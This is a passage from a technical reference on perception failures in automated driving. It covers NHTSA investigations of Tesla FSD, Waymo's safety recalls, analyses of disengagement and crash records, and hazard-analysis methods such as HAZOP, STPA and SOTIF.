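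In 2024, Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less intrusive by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why it made the change and whether it had tested the effect on drivers. A driver who is not looking at the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message, although it may be less annoying when the alarm is false. The agency also asked about every update since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates made the software miss more real hazards.

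### Tesla's update and its photon-counting claim

After analysing the nine crashes, Tesla told investigators that its updated system for detecting degraded visibility might have affected three of them. This was Tesla's own estimate, made in hindsight, and the update might not have prevented those crashes. Tesla did not suggest that the update would have made a difference in the other six. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and updated systems, and in March 2026 it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

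The other answer is that sun glare no longer impairs newer software. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the notice that closed the preliminary evaluation. The phrase suggests that FSD uses the image sensor's raw brightness readings instead of a processed image. A camera's processor compresses a wide range of brightness into an ordinary image, which can wash out detail near the sun that the raw readings may still contain.

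Even if photon counting works as Tesla describes, it would address only some of the conditions under investigation. It could help with some kinds of glare, but raw readings cannot recover detail where sunlight has driven the sensor to its maximum, and they help less when light scatters off a dirty windscreen and covers a dark car with haze. In fog and dust, much of the obstacle's light never reaches the lens.

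In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for test results on photon counting, a list of the hardware and software versions that use it, and an assessment of whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash. The agency also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. NHTSA has not published the document, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers believed.

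In the letter, the agency also asked whether Tesla's public statements about FSD were accurate. The company had written that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over when visibility worsens.

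Tesla had until 12 August to reply. The July letter is the latest public document in the investigation, which remains at the stage before a possible recall.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened a separate investigation on 7 October 2025, a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million Teslas, into FSD's behaviour at junctions in ordinary visibility. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most of the reports describe cars driving through red lights or moving into lanes meant for oncoming traffic.

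In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of these cars had first come to a complete stop. Other drivers complained that their Teslas failed to stop fully or displayed the wrong signal colour.

A wrong colour on the display points to a perception error, but the cause is less clear when a car stops at a red light and then drives through it. The software may have misread the light, applied another lane's green light to its own lane, or read the signal correctly and gone anyway. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so something about that junction may have caused the errors, much as the faded line at the Mountain View gore probably misled Autopilot. Tesla has since taken action at the Joppa junction, but NHTSA has not said what Tesla changed.

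Drivers have little time to catch this mistake. A car that accelerates from a stop at 2 metres per second squared covers its first 5 m in 2.2 seconds, and it moves off just as it would on a green light. Some complainants told NHTSA that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do.

The lane errors include crossing double yellow lines while driving straight, turning the wrong way into a road despite wrong-way signs, and going straight from a turn-only lane. In each case, the software may have missed the line or sign, or it may have detected it and still planned a path that violated it. A driver's complaint is rarely enough to tell which happened.

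By 3 December 2025, the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62. In a letter that day, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for data that could distinguish the possible causes. For every crash, Tesla had to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing what signals, signs and lane markings the software perceived, whether it perceived them correctly, whether its perception conflicted with the map, and what it planned to do. Tesla also had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The letter is the latest public document in the investigation file, so the causes remain unknown.

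### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar, radar and detailed maps, so glare should not blind them completely. They still entered closed freeway work zones 13 times in April and May 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one entry on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp-closure signs into pre-planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

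Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix entries until it could put new operating measures in place. It restricted freeway driving again after the Bay Area entries, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars. The report gives the cause as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing" to notice a work zone.

Failing to recognise a work zone is a perception error. Lidar can measure a cone's shape and position precisely, so the cars may well have detected each cone. But a world model that contains every cone is still wrong if it records the lane behind them as open. Prioritising other hazards is a decision error, in which the software might correctly identify a lane as closed but move into it anyway, for example to avoid a slow vehicle.

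The wording "and/or" does not show how many entries had each cause. Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, so the uncertainty is mainly about the seven Bay Area cars, which may have made either mistake or both. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported only the failure to recognise closures, which makes the fault sound more like a pure perception problem than Waymo's own account does.

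The June software update addressed both causes by improving the recognition of work zones and giving them more priority over other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects a possible work zone, rather than only when it is certain of one. By contrast, the simulated openpilot accelerated into a car whose position it was unsure of. Separately, Waymo improved its advance information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. The company resumed freeway driving from 25 June and finished updating the cars four days later.

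Closed-lane incidents resumed in the autumn. Waymo reported eight more between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back freeway traffic and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. The order applies to both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's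 *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 cars. The company said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). At the end of November, keeping the cars off freeways was still the only fix.

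The June update evidently did not solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. The 13 entries before the update and the 11 after it do not show whether the rate fell, because Waymo has not published how many work zones its cars passed correctly in either period.

Fifteen of the 24 entries happened on just three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Human drivers mostly misread closures independently, but cars with the same software and maps are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, one after another, until somebody steps in. Road workers could then face several cars in one night, even if the average rate of entries were low.

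### When the car detects the hazard and drives on

The flooded-road recall of May 2026, described earlier, is the clearest contrast with the closed lanes. Waymo described a defect in which a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane, so the car could detect the danger and still respond too weakly.

Waymo's first response, on 20 April, the day of the incident, was to use weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. In May it told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy. Such a limit works without improving the car's software, provided that the company can predict where the hazard will be. Forecasts of heavy rain give some warning of floods, but a road crew can close a lane at short notice, which is probably one reason Waymo had to give up freeways altogether.

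American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a different decision error, introduced by a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. The cars' sensors worked normally, but the software wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved the car out of the way.

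Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to this behaviour. It finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, but in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Some of them may have had a different cause from the one the update targeted, because a car can pass a stopped bus for several reasons, including a failure to detect the stop arm.

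The second recall of November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions and then temporarily lost sight of the officer because something blocked its view. The update was complete by 6 November. Waymo has not explained the fault in detail, but the incident resembles the tracking failures described earlier. A car may need to retain an instruction after it loses sight of the person who gave it.

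At least one of Waymo's recalls since 2025 seems to have been mainly for a detection fault. In May 2025, Waymo recalled software in 1,212 cars after low-speed collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). A hanging chain is so thin that it returns few laser points and covers few pixels.

| Recall filed | Cars | What the cars did | Likely source of the error |
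|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains and gates | Mainly perception |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off too early beside stopped school buses | Prediction and decision |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water but did not stop | Mainly decision |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway work zones | Perception, decision or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes again | Not yet established |
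| November 2026 | 4,488 | Mishandled an officer's directions | Possibly memory of an earlier observation |

The classifications in the last column are inferred from Waymo's brief descriptions. An investigator with the cars' logs might classify some cases differently.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla and Waymo are the main examples in a long-running dispute over whether cameras alone are enough for automated driving. Supporters of cameras point out that people drive by sight, that road signs and markings are designed for eyes, and that extra sensors add cost and can contradict the cameras. Critics answer that a car with only one kind of sensor has no backup when that sensor fails. The NHTSA files are relevant to both positions but do not settle the dispute.

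The Tesla investigation supports the critics on one point. Glare, fog and dust impair all of a car's cameras in the same way, so a second camera looking in the same direction adds little protection. Radar keeps working in all three conditions. In each of the further crashes described in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost or missed a vehicle ahead, and a vehicle's large metal body reflects radar well.

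Whether radar would have prevented those crashes depends on how the software used it. Radar could have directly measured the distance and speed of a moving vehicle ahead, but many systems would have ignored the signal from a stationary one as a possible sign or bridge. Ford's emergency braking relies on both sensors together, so radar could not simply replace a blinded camera. Radar protects a car in glare only if the software can brake on radar alone, which will sometimes cause unnecessary braking. Radar is also less reliable at detecting pedestrians, so it might not have saved the one person killed in the nine crashes.

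Radar could also help detect failing cameras, even if the car does not brake on the radar signal. A camera-only system has to detect a loss of visibility from its own images. If radar detects a moving vehicle at 60 m and the cameras detect nothing, the disagreement is evidence that the cameras are failing. The software could then warn the driver and slow the car gently while visibility is only partly reduced.

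Defenders of the camera-only design reasonably argue that a car can slow down when it cannot see well, as a human driver is supposed to. In fog that limits its view to 50 m, a car that recognises obstacles as soon as they appear and brakes within half a second can stop within that distance from about 48 mph. But the car has to know how far it can see, so the whole design depends on degradation detection, the component whose failures NHTSA is investigating.

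The Waymo recalls suggest that adding sensors is not enough to make a car safe. Lidar could locate the cones but could not determine that the lane was closed. Only a camera can read the words on a ramp-closure sign, and a stored map helps only if somebody has entered the closure. Better sensors would probably have done little to prevent the school-bus or flooded-road errors either, since the cars had already detected the bus and the water. A camera-only car would have the same trouble interpreting what it detects, in addition to its problems with visibility.

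Comparing the number of incidents would be misleading. The Tesla investigation covers more than three million cars, whose drivers can correct mistakes, usually without leaving a public record. Waymo runs a few thousand driverless cars, and its staff review unusual events. Waymo found its first school-bus error through its own monitoring, before any citation, whereas Tesla told NHTSA that it could not uniformly identify even its crashes. A longer list of known errors may therefore partly reflect better records.

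A fairer test would compare similar cars on the same roads with and without radar. Tesla is unusually well placed to provide one because it sold both kinds of car and changed its software for them. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for any tests in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and for the distance at which each version of the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sun.

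## Fleet records: how often perception is to blame

Crash investigations and recall files explain particular failures, but they cover too few events to show how much unsafe driving comes from perception errors. Two larger American records seem better suited to that question. California collects reports on test cars whose automation switched off, and NHTSA requires crash reports nationwide. Researchers who sorted these records reached very different answers, with one group blaming perception for 21% of the events it studied and another for none. Neither figure is a reliable estimate, mainly because the companies write their own descriptions of the causes.

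### Who writes down the cause

Until 2026, companies testing automated vehicles on California's public roads had to report every *disengagement* to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A disengagement occurs when the automation shuts itself off, or when the safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or some other concern. The latest reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Companies did not have to report simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, or driving under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service.

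The DMV form asked who ended the automated driving and left a space for the company to describe the cause. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) point out in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* that the DMV gave no list of causes to choose from. Many companies reused stock sentences. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions in the 6,584 reports for 2023, an average of about 21 reports per description. In one description, a test driver took over because the car was too close to the edge of its lane, and the company gave the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue", which could mean a perception error or almost anything else.

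NHTSA's Standing General Order covers crashes in which the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. For Level 2 systems, it originally covered only crashes involving a pedestrian or cyclist and more serious crashes, such as those with an airbag deployment, a tow or a trip to hospital. For an ADS, it covered almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that the damage thresholds have been closer to those for police reports since June 2025.

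The company fills in fields for the vehicles' movements, points of contact and injuries, and writes a short narrative. No field records whether the software had detected the other vehicle. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) merged 2,703 of these records, with 137 fields between them, and searched for groups of similar crashes. That method can find circumstances that often occur together, but not unrecorded detection errors.

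### What researchers found in California's reports

Song and colleagues cite Boggs and colleagues, who attributed 35% of the disengagements reported up to 2018 to planning, 26% to hardware and software, 21% to perception and 7% to control.

Fu and colleagues sorted more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021. They counted a report as a fault if the company clearly described a hardware, software or other system fault, and set aside cases in which the car correctly switched itself off without any danger. Functional insufficiencies, where the system works as built but is not good enough, caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. In Boggs and colleagues' figures, perception, planning and control together outnumber hardware and software problems by only about 2.4 to 1, although the two studies' categories do not match exactly.

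Fu and colleagues also divided the wrong outputs into 16 types, six of which are perception errors, such as missed objects and misread signs. The most common groups were errors in the world model and in the planned motion. Neither group's size shows how common perception errors were, because the world-model group also includes outdated maps, errors in the car's own position and wrong predictions, and misread signs and lane markings belong to a separate traffic-rule group.

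Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in road-test videos. They identified 71 situations with wrong outputs and judged that 62 (87%) could have caused a collision or another hazard if the driver had not stepped in or other people had behaved differently. That share probably overstates the danger of an ordinary error, because people are more likely to publish videos with dramatic moments and viewers are more likely to notice errors that affect the driving.

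Ward used software to group the 312 descriptions from 2023 into eight clusters, then named each cluster after its most common words. The largest cluster, for decisions that departed from expected safe behaviour, accounted for 3,566 reports. In 1,926 of these, the company blamed a wrong prediction that led to an unsatisfactory plan. Those 1,926 reports, 29% of the year's total, concern prediction rather than perception.

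Since companies repeat stock sentences, the 29% may mostly reflect how one or two of them phrase their reports. The software also dropped hyphenated words, so "non-inclement weather" became "weather". That word is among the most common in the cluster Ward named "Adverse Condition System Failures", but some of those reports may describe fine weather. The word "perception" appears in five of the eight clusters, so no single cluster measures perception errors.

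Song and colleagues studied crashes instead. They collected 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself, 41 of which included a disengagement. They judged that the operator took over as a precaution in 19 cases and because of a reckless road user in 16. Three disengagements followed an unwanted movement by the car, two were planned and one was an operator's error. They attributed none of the 41 to a problem with perception, hardware or software.

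Despite that zero, perception may have failed in some of the 41 cases. A perception error may have caused the three unwanted movements. When an operator takes over as a precaution, no one learns whether the car would have reacted in time. Another road user hit the automated car in 92% of the 168 crashes, so the sample contains few in which the car drove into something it might have missed.

### Why the answers differ

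Companies can classify the same error in different ways. Suppose a car detects a cyclist late. With only a few positions to work from, it predicts the wrong path, the planner keeps the car moving, and the test driver brakes. The company could blame perception, prediction, planning or the driver's caution, and each answer would be partly right. A company that records where the error began will report more perception errors than one that records the last step, even if their cars are identical.

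Studies also differ on how often people end the automated driving. In Boggs and colleagues' sample, people initiated 25% of disengagements. Ward cites a later study of reports up to 2020 in which test drivers initiated 80%, often because they were uncomfortable with a manoeuvre or did not trust the car. Some of those takeovers may not have involved an error.

The studies also count different events. Song and colleagues cite a finding that one disengagement in 178 led to a crash. A study of all disengagements therefore mostly counts harmless events, while a study of those linked to crashes covers a small and unusual subset. Test drivers are there to catch the car's visible mistakes, so the crashes that still happen may more often have causes the test driver cannot control, such as an inattentive driver in the car behind.

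Perception's share of disengagements can also change when perception itself does not. If a company has 100 disengagements, 20 of them due to perception, and eliminates 60 of the other 80, perception's share rises from 20% to 50% even though it still causes 20 disengagements.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can count events accurately to comply with a rule without the count being a valid measure of safety. The California DMV said it did not design its disengagement reports for comparing companies. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it dropped the reports because companies had to include precautionary and routine takeovers, so the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety.

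The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes replacement rules that require companies to report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. A system failure is a "malfunction or degradation" that prevents the system from driving reliably and makes the test driver take over. If companies count only broken parts as system failures, the new record will leave out most perception errors, because they happen when nothing is broken.

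The hard-braking reports rely on measured braking, not on anyone's account of the cause. Under the DMV's proposed version, a test car's braking counts if it exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. These reports should include the more violent cases of phantom braking, but they will also include necessary emergency stops and miss every case in which the car should have braked and did not.

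### What the federal crash reports add

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS started with 1,692 federal records on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on one crash, and removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, incidents with the automation off, and events that were not really crashes, such as driving over small debris. After they removed two more with incomplete narratives, 736 crashes remained.

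They judged that the automated vehicle was the primary contributor to 52 of these crashes and may have been in another 25, together about 10% of the total. Perception errors were probably the main cause of a smaller share, because the 10% also includes crashes caused by prediction and planning errors. However, the 10% is not a firm upper limit, because the judgements rest on the companies' own narratives. Perception errors may also have contributed to crashes that were mainly someone else's fault.

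Other researchers have inferred perception errors from where the vehicle was damaged. *AVOID* (Zheng, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2023) combined federal and California records and found that the front of the automated vehicle was the most common point of impact. It attributed this to vehicles failing to recognise a hazard or confusing it with the background. But a car can also have frontal damage because it detected an obstacle and braked too late, or because someone cut in front of it. More than half of the vehicles in the data were using Level 2 assistance, so their drivers had also failed to prevent the crash.

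The type of crash is better evidence. A car that fails to detect a stopped vehicle will rear-end it, and one that fails to detect a pole will have a single-vehicle crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers 2,450 federal ADS crashes from 2021 to 2026 and compares those up to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless vehicle hit the one in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers as a whole, the ratio is one to one. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 19% to 56% as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash.

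Both results suggest that driverless vehicles seldom run into things they have failed to detect. Cautious speeds and longer following distances would produce the same results, though, and these figures describe only the mix of crashes, not how often they happen. Needless braking could also distort the rear-end ratio by making other drivers hit the automated car more often. Jang found no sign of this, since the automated vehicles in rear-end crashes were already stationary slightly less often than human-driven ones. But that doesn't rule out needless braking, because a car that brakes for an object that isn't there may still be moving when the car behind hits it.

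In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) of NHTSA similarly sorted 1,493 ADS crashes by what the vehicle was doing beforehand and how the collision occurred. According to Teoh and colleagues, the form has a field for the vehicle's movement before the crash but none for crash type, which had to be worked out from the narratives. Counting crashes by cause would require information that the form does not collect.

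### Redacted and incomplete reports

Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the narratives they read had passages blacked out, and some were redacted completely. They recommend that NHTSA forbid complete redactions and require companies to state who or what was driving immediately before impact.

The unredacted parts are also incomplete. Jang had a language model read each narrative and compared the results with the other fields in the same report. Of 112 crashes with a recorded airbag deployment, at least 20 had narratives that did not mention it. In at least 237 of 512 reports, the narrative did not mention the police even though another field named a police agency.

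The companies' wording may also obscure which vehicle hit the other. According to the contact points in the reports, the automated vehicle struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the narratives. Jang had told it to ignore fault and consider only the contact, and attributes the misses to the operators' framing, though some may be the model's mistakes. Narratives that leave this unclear are a weak source for whether the car detected the other vehicle.

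NHTSA warns that some companies even misreported the type of system, listing Level 2 systems as ADS or the reverse. For Level 2 crashes, the records support little more than a count. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three crashes in which Tesla reported that one of these systems was on, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them.

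A report could show whether perception was to blame if it included when the car first detected the other road user and its estimate of their position. Manufacturers may have this data in their logs, and NHTSA asked Tesla for similar data in its red-light investigation, but neither public record includes it.

### What Waymo's crash rate implies

The crash rate matters too, because a fleet that crashes often can have many crashes caused by perception errors even if their share is low. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so its crash rate can be calculated. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains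 that other companies do not publish enough mileage for such a comparison.

Teoh and colleagues independently reached a similar result, although they had to rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Over about 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers in the same areas. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rates were about equal.

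The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance, calculated from the crash rates that Teoh and colleagues report.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle in front (two vehicles) | 2 | 22 |
| Hit from behind (two vehicles) | 13 | 22 |
| Hit a fixed object | 1 | 7 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 4 |
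| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 3 |
| Any type, with an injury | 14 | 75 |

Collisions with the vehicle in front, which are a likely result of the system missing a vehicle, fell the most. Crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind fell less, and the difference could be due to chance. Phantom braking could be one reason, but so could Waymo cars stopping more readily than the drivers behind expect. The numbers for pedestrians and cyclists are too small to support a conclusion.

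Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was, or may have been, the primary contributor to 10 of its 64 driverless crashes, or about one every 5 million miles. If those judgements are right, Waymo's perception errors were the main cause of at most 10 of the crashes.

Some of the gap in injuries is unrelated to driving. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference between ADS and human crashes in how often somebody is injured. That estimate covers only severity after a crash occurs, so it does not affect the 68% reduction in crashes.

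Perception errors can be common even when the crash rate is low. Waymo's cars may miss objects for a few frames many times a day without consequence, because the tracker, another sensor or another road user makes up for the error. Waymo's low crash rate is also weak evidence of how well cameras work alone, since its cars have other sensors too, and it does not apply to Level 2 cars.

Comparing fatal crash rates requires far more mileage. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without one, as Waymo did.

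Crash rates also leave out dangerous errors that don't end in a collision. For example, Waymo vehicles have entered closed freeway lanes where people could have been working, but these entries don't appear in the injury figures.

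## How engineers find perception failure modes in advance

Crash and fleet records reveal a failure only after it has happened on the road, and they often omit its cause. Engineers therefore also try to list failure modes while still designing the system. A failure mode is a specific way a function can go wrong, such as a lane-keeping system mistaking the next lane's line for its own. Some methods start from the perception software's output, while others start from steering commands or from road and weather conditions.

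### Prompts for each thing the car perceives

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to analyse flows through pipework. Analysts apply a fixed list of prompts, such as "more" and "less", to each property of a flow, such as its pressure, and work out what would happen in each case. Molloy and McDermid (2022) adapted this method at the University of York in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*. They apply the prompts to what the perception software reports, such as the lane markings or the distance to the car ahead.

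Most of the ten prompts, including "not", "more", "less", "other than" and "late", come from the original method. An added prompt, "intermittent", covers objects that appear in some images but not others, or whose type keeps changing, as happened in the Tempe crash.

For a camera-based lane-centring system, they analysed six properties: the drivable area, the lane markings, the car's position in the lane, its direction, and the curvature of the road now and further ahead. This gave 26 deviations, and they considered the effect of each on motorways, A roads and city streets. Three of them are:

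| Property and prompt | What the software reports | What the car may do | Some possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane markings, "less" | Fewer lines than the road has | Cross into the next lane, or into oncoming traffic on an A road | Faulty camera, misinterpreted image, obscured markings |
| Lane markings, "other than" | Something else as a lane line | Drive on the hard shoulder or in a bus or cycle lane | Misinterpreted image, conflict with the car's stored data |
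| Curvature ahead, "less" | A gentler bend than the real one | Enter the bend too fast and leave the lane or road | Faulty camera, misinterpreted image |

The first row covers the worn line in low sun described at the start of this reference. The second covers tyre marks, cracks and shadows. Molloy and McDermid show a similar error, in which a system that helps aircraft follow painted lines on the ground also detected the joins in the concrete. They classify this error under "more", so the prompts overlap.

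Here is a worked example of the third row. In a bend, a car's sideways acceleration is its speed squared divided by the bend's radius, and Molloy and McDermid cite a UN limit of 3 metres per second squared for automatic steering. A car can therefore take a bend with a 100 m radius at up to 17.3 metres per second (39 mph). If the camera system overestimates the radius as 200 m, the car may enter at 24.5 metres per second (55 mph) and would need twice the permitted acceleration to stay in its lane. If the steering system keeps to the limit, the car drifts outward across 0.8 m of spare room in about 0.7 seconds.

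For each dangerous row, the analysts write a safety requirement. If a sensor might report nothing, for example, they can require that it diagnose its own failures or that another sensor check it.

The table identifies dangerous errors better than it identifies the road conditions that produce them. The same few causes recur in almost every row, and "environmental factors obscure markings" could mean snow, glare, fog or wet leaves. A single row also covers both a line that disappears for one frame and a line that disappears for a minute. Czarnecki and Kuwajima address this by working backwards from the car's dangerous behaviour to the size and duration of the error needed to cause it. They call the result a hazardous error pattern, such as the total time the detector misses an obstacle as the car approaches it.

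Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that competent designers might find these errors without the method, but reply that such errors still get into cars on the road. They had only begun to try the method on a small delivery robot, so their paper shows how to use it but does not show that it finds more errors than experienced designers do.

### Commands that become unsafe

In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, analysts diagram who or what controls the car, list the commands each controller can give, and ask when each command would be dangerous. They then look for what could cause those dangerous commands.

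*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for NHTSA, includes a diagram with six commands. The lane-centring controller can steer, switch the system on, or switch it off. The driver can turn the system on or off with the switch, or take back the steering.

Becker and colleagues examined how every command a car's controller gives could be unsafe in each relevant situation. For example, if the car has drifted to the right and needs to steer left, the controller may fail to give the command, or give it too late, too weakly or for too long. They found 48 unsafe control actions and traced them to 1,005 possible causes, such as a loose connection to the lane sensors, or a controller that does not account for another system's effect on the car's direction.

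Some systems switch off when they detect that the driver is not paying attention. This is unsafe even without a perception error, because nobody is steering if the driver does not respond. An analysis of lane-marking detection would miss this problem, since the car may have detected every line correctly.

The same study also applied HAZOP to the system's 24 functions, which allows a rough comparison with STPA. Both methods found the same five hazards to the vehicle, and STPA added a sixth, in which neither the driver nor the system steers. The researchers then merged the sixth with a hazard about poor handovers, so the choice of method made little difference at this level of detail.

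The researchers derived five safety goals from the five hazards: the system must not steer too little, steer too much, drop out unexpectedly, hand over control badly or obstruct other systems in the car. To meet these goals, they wrote 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones that fall outside the part of ISO 26262 they were following.

Only three of the 47 requirements are specific to lane detection. The first two require the cameras and other lane sensors, and data sources such as GPS and maps, to support the system's planned response to a fault. The third applies to designs that use different types of sensor as backups for each other, and requires cross-checks between them to be as effective as checks between identical sensors. One of the additional requirements sets a minimum reporting rate but leaves the number "TBD" (to be determined). A detector could meet this requirement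 while reporting the wrong line, because it covers only how often the detector reports.

None of these requirements specifies how worn a line the detector must find, from how far away, or how often it may be wrong. The study covered only electronic malfunctions, and excluded perception failures and poor lighting when the electronics work normally. The researchers still derived one broader requirement, that the controller must detect perception failures caused by weather, lighting, skid marks or "ghost markings". This is a form of degradation detection, so it would not make the system better at finding the lane.

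NHTSA published the study in August 2018, five months after a Tesla apparently followed the wrong line in Mountain View. That kind of error was outside the study's main scope, but STPA can also be used to analyze it. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes later work that used STPA to study lane keeping under different triggering conditions.

Molloy and McDermid prefer STPA for whole vehicles and HAZOP for perception, because perception is mainly a flow of information. They found STPA hard to apply where the driver and the car share control, as at Level 2, but say analysts can extend it to cover this.

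### The search for triggering conditions

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, requires engineers to look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness in the design into dangerous behaviour. They start with known weaknesses, such as poor detection of faint lines, and a list of scene factors in the standard. A triggering condition remains "potential" until there is evidence that it affects the system.

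Engineers have to define a condition in numbers before they can test it. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023), Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues define heavy snow as visibility of at most 500 m, light between 1 and 2,000 lux, and reduced road friction. For heavy snow at night, their software replaces the snow's light range with the night-time limit of less than 1 lux. Engineers then compare the results from these conditions with results from normal conditions.

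This way of combining conditions can miss their joint effects. Rain at night covers the road with headlamp reflections, which neither dry nights nor rainy days produce to the same degree. A test that only made the scene darker and the road more slippery would omit these reflections.

Some faults also don't fit clearly under just one standard, either ISO 21448 or ISO 26262, which covers broken parts. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a cracked lens that lets in moisture involves both, and a camera that slips out of alignment with age could come under either. If separate teams handle the two standards, each may assume the other has covered such a fault.

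### Finding conditions that nobody listed

In all these methods, somebody has to think of the condition first. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, developed a way at Bosch to find conditions that the experts had left out. It looks for detection errors that the known conditions do not explain. Their data came from lidar, mostly on European motorways, but the same steps could be used with cameras:

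1. Experts draw a diagram of the conditions they expect to cause missed objects. Here these included objects that are partly hidden or cut off at the edge of the view, and reflections, which in turn depend on the road surface and the light. With a probability attached to each combination, the diagram is a *Bayesian network*.
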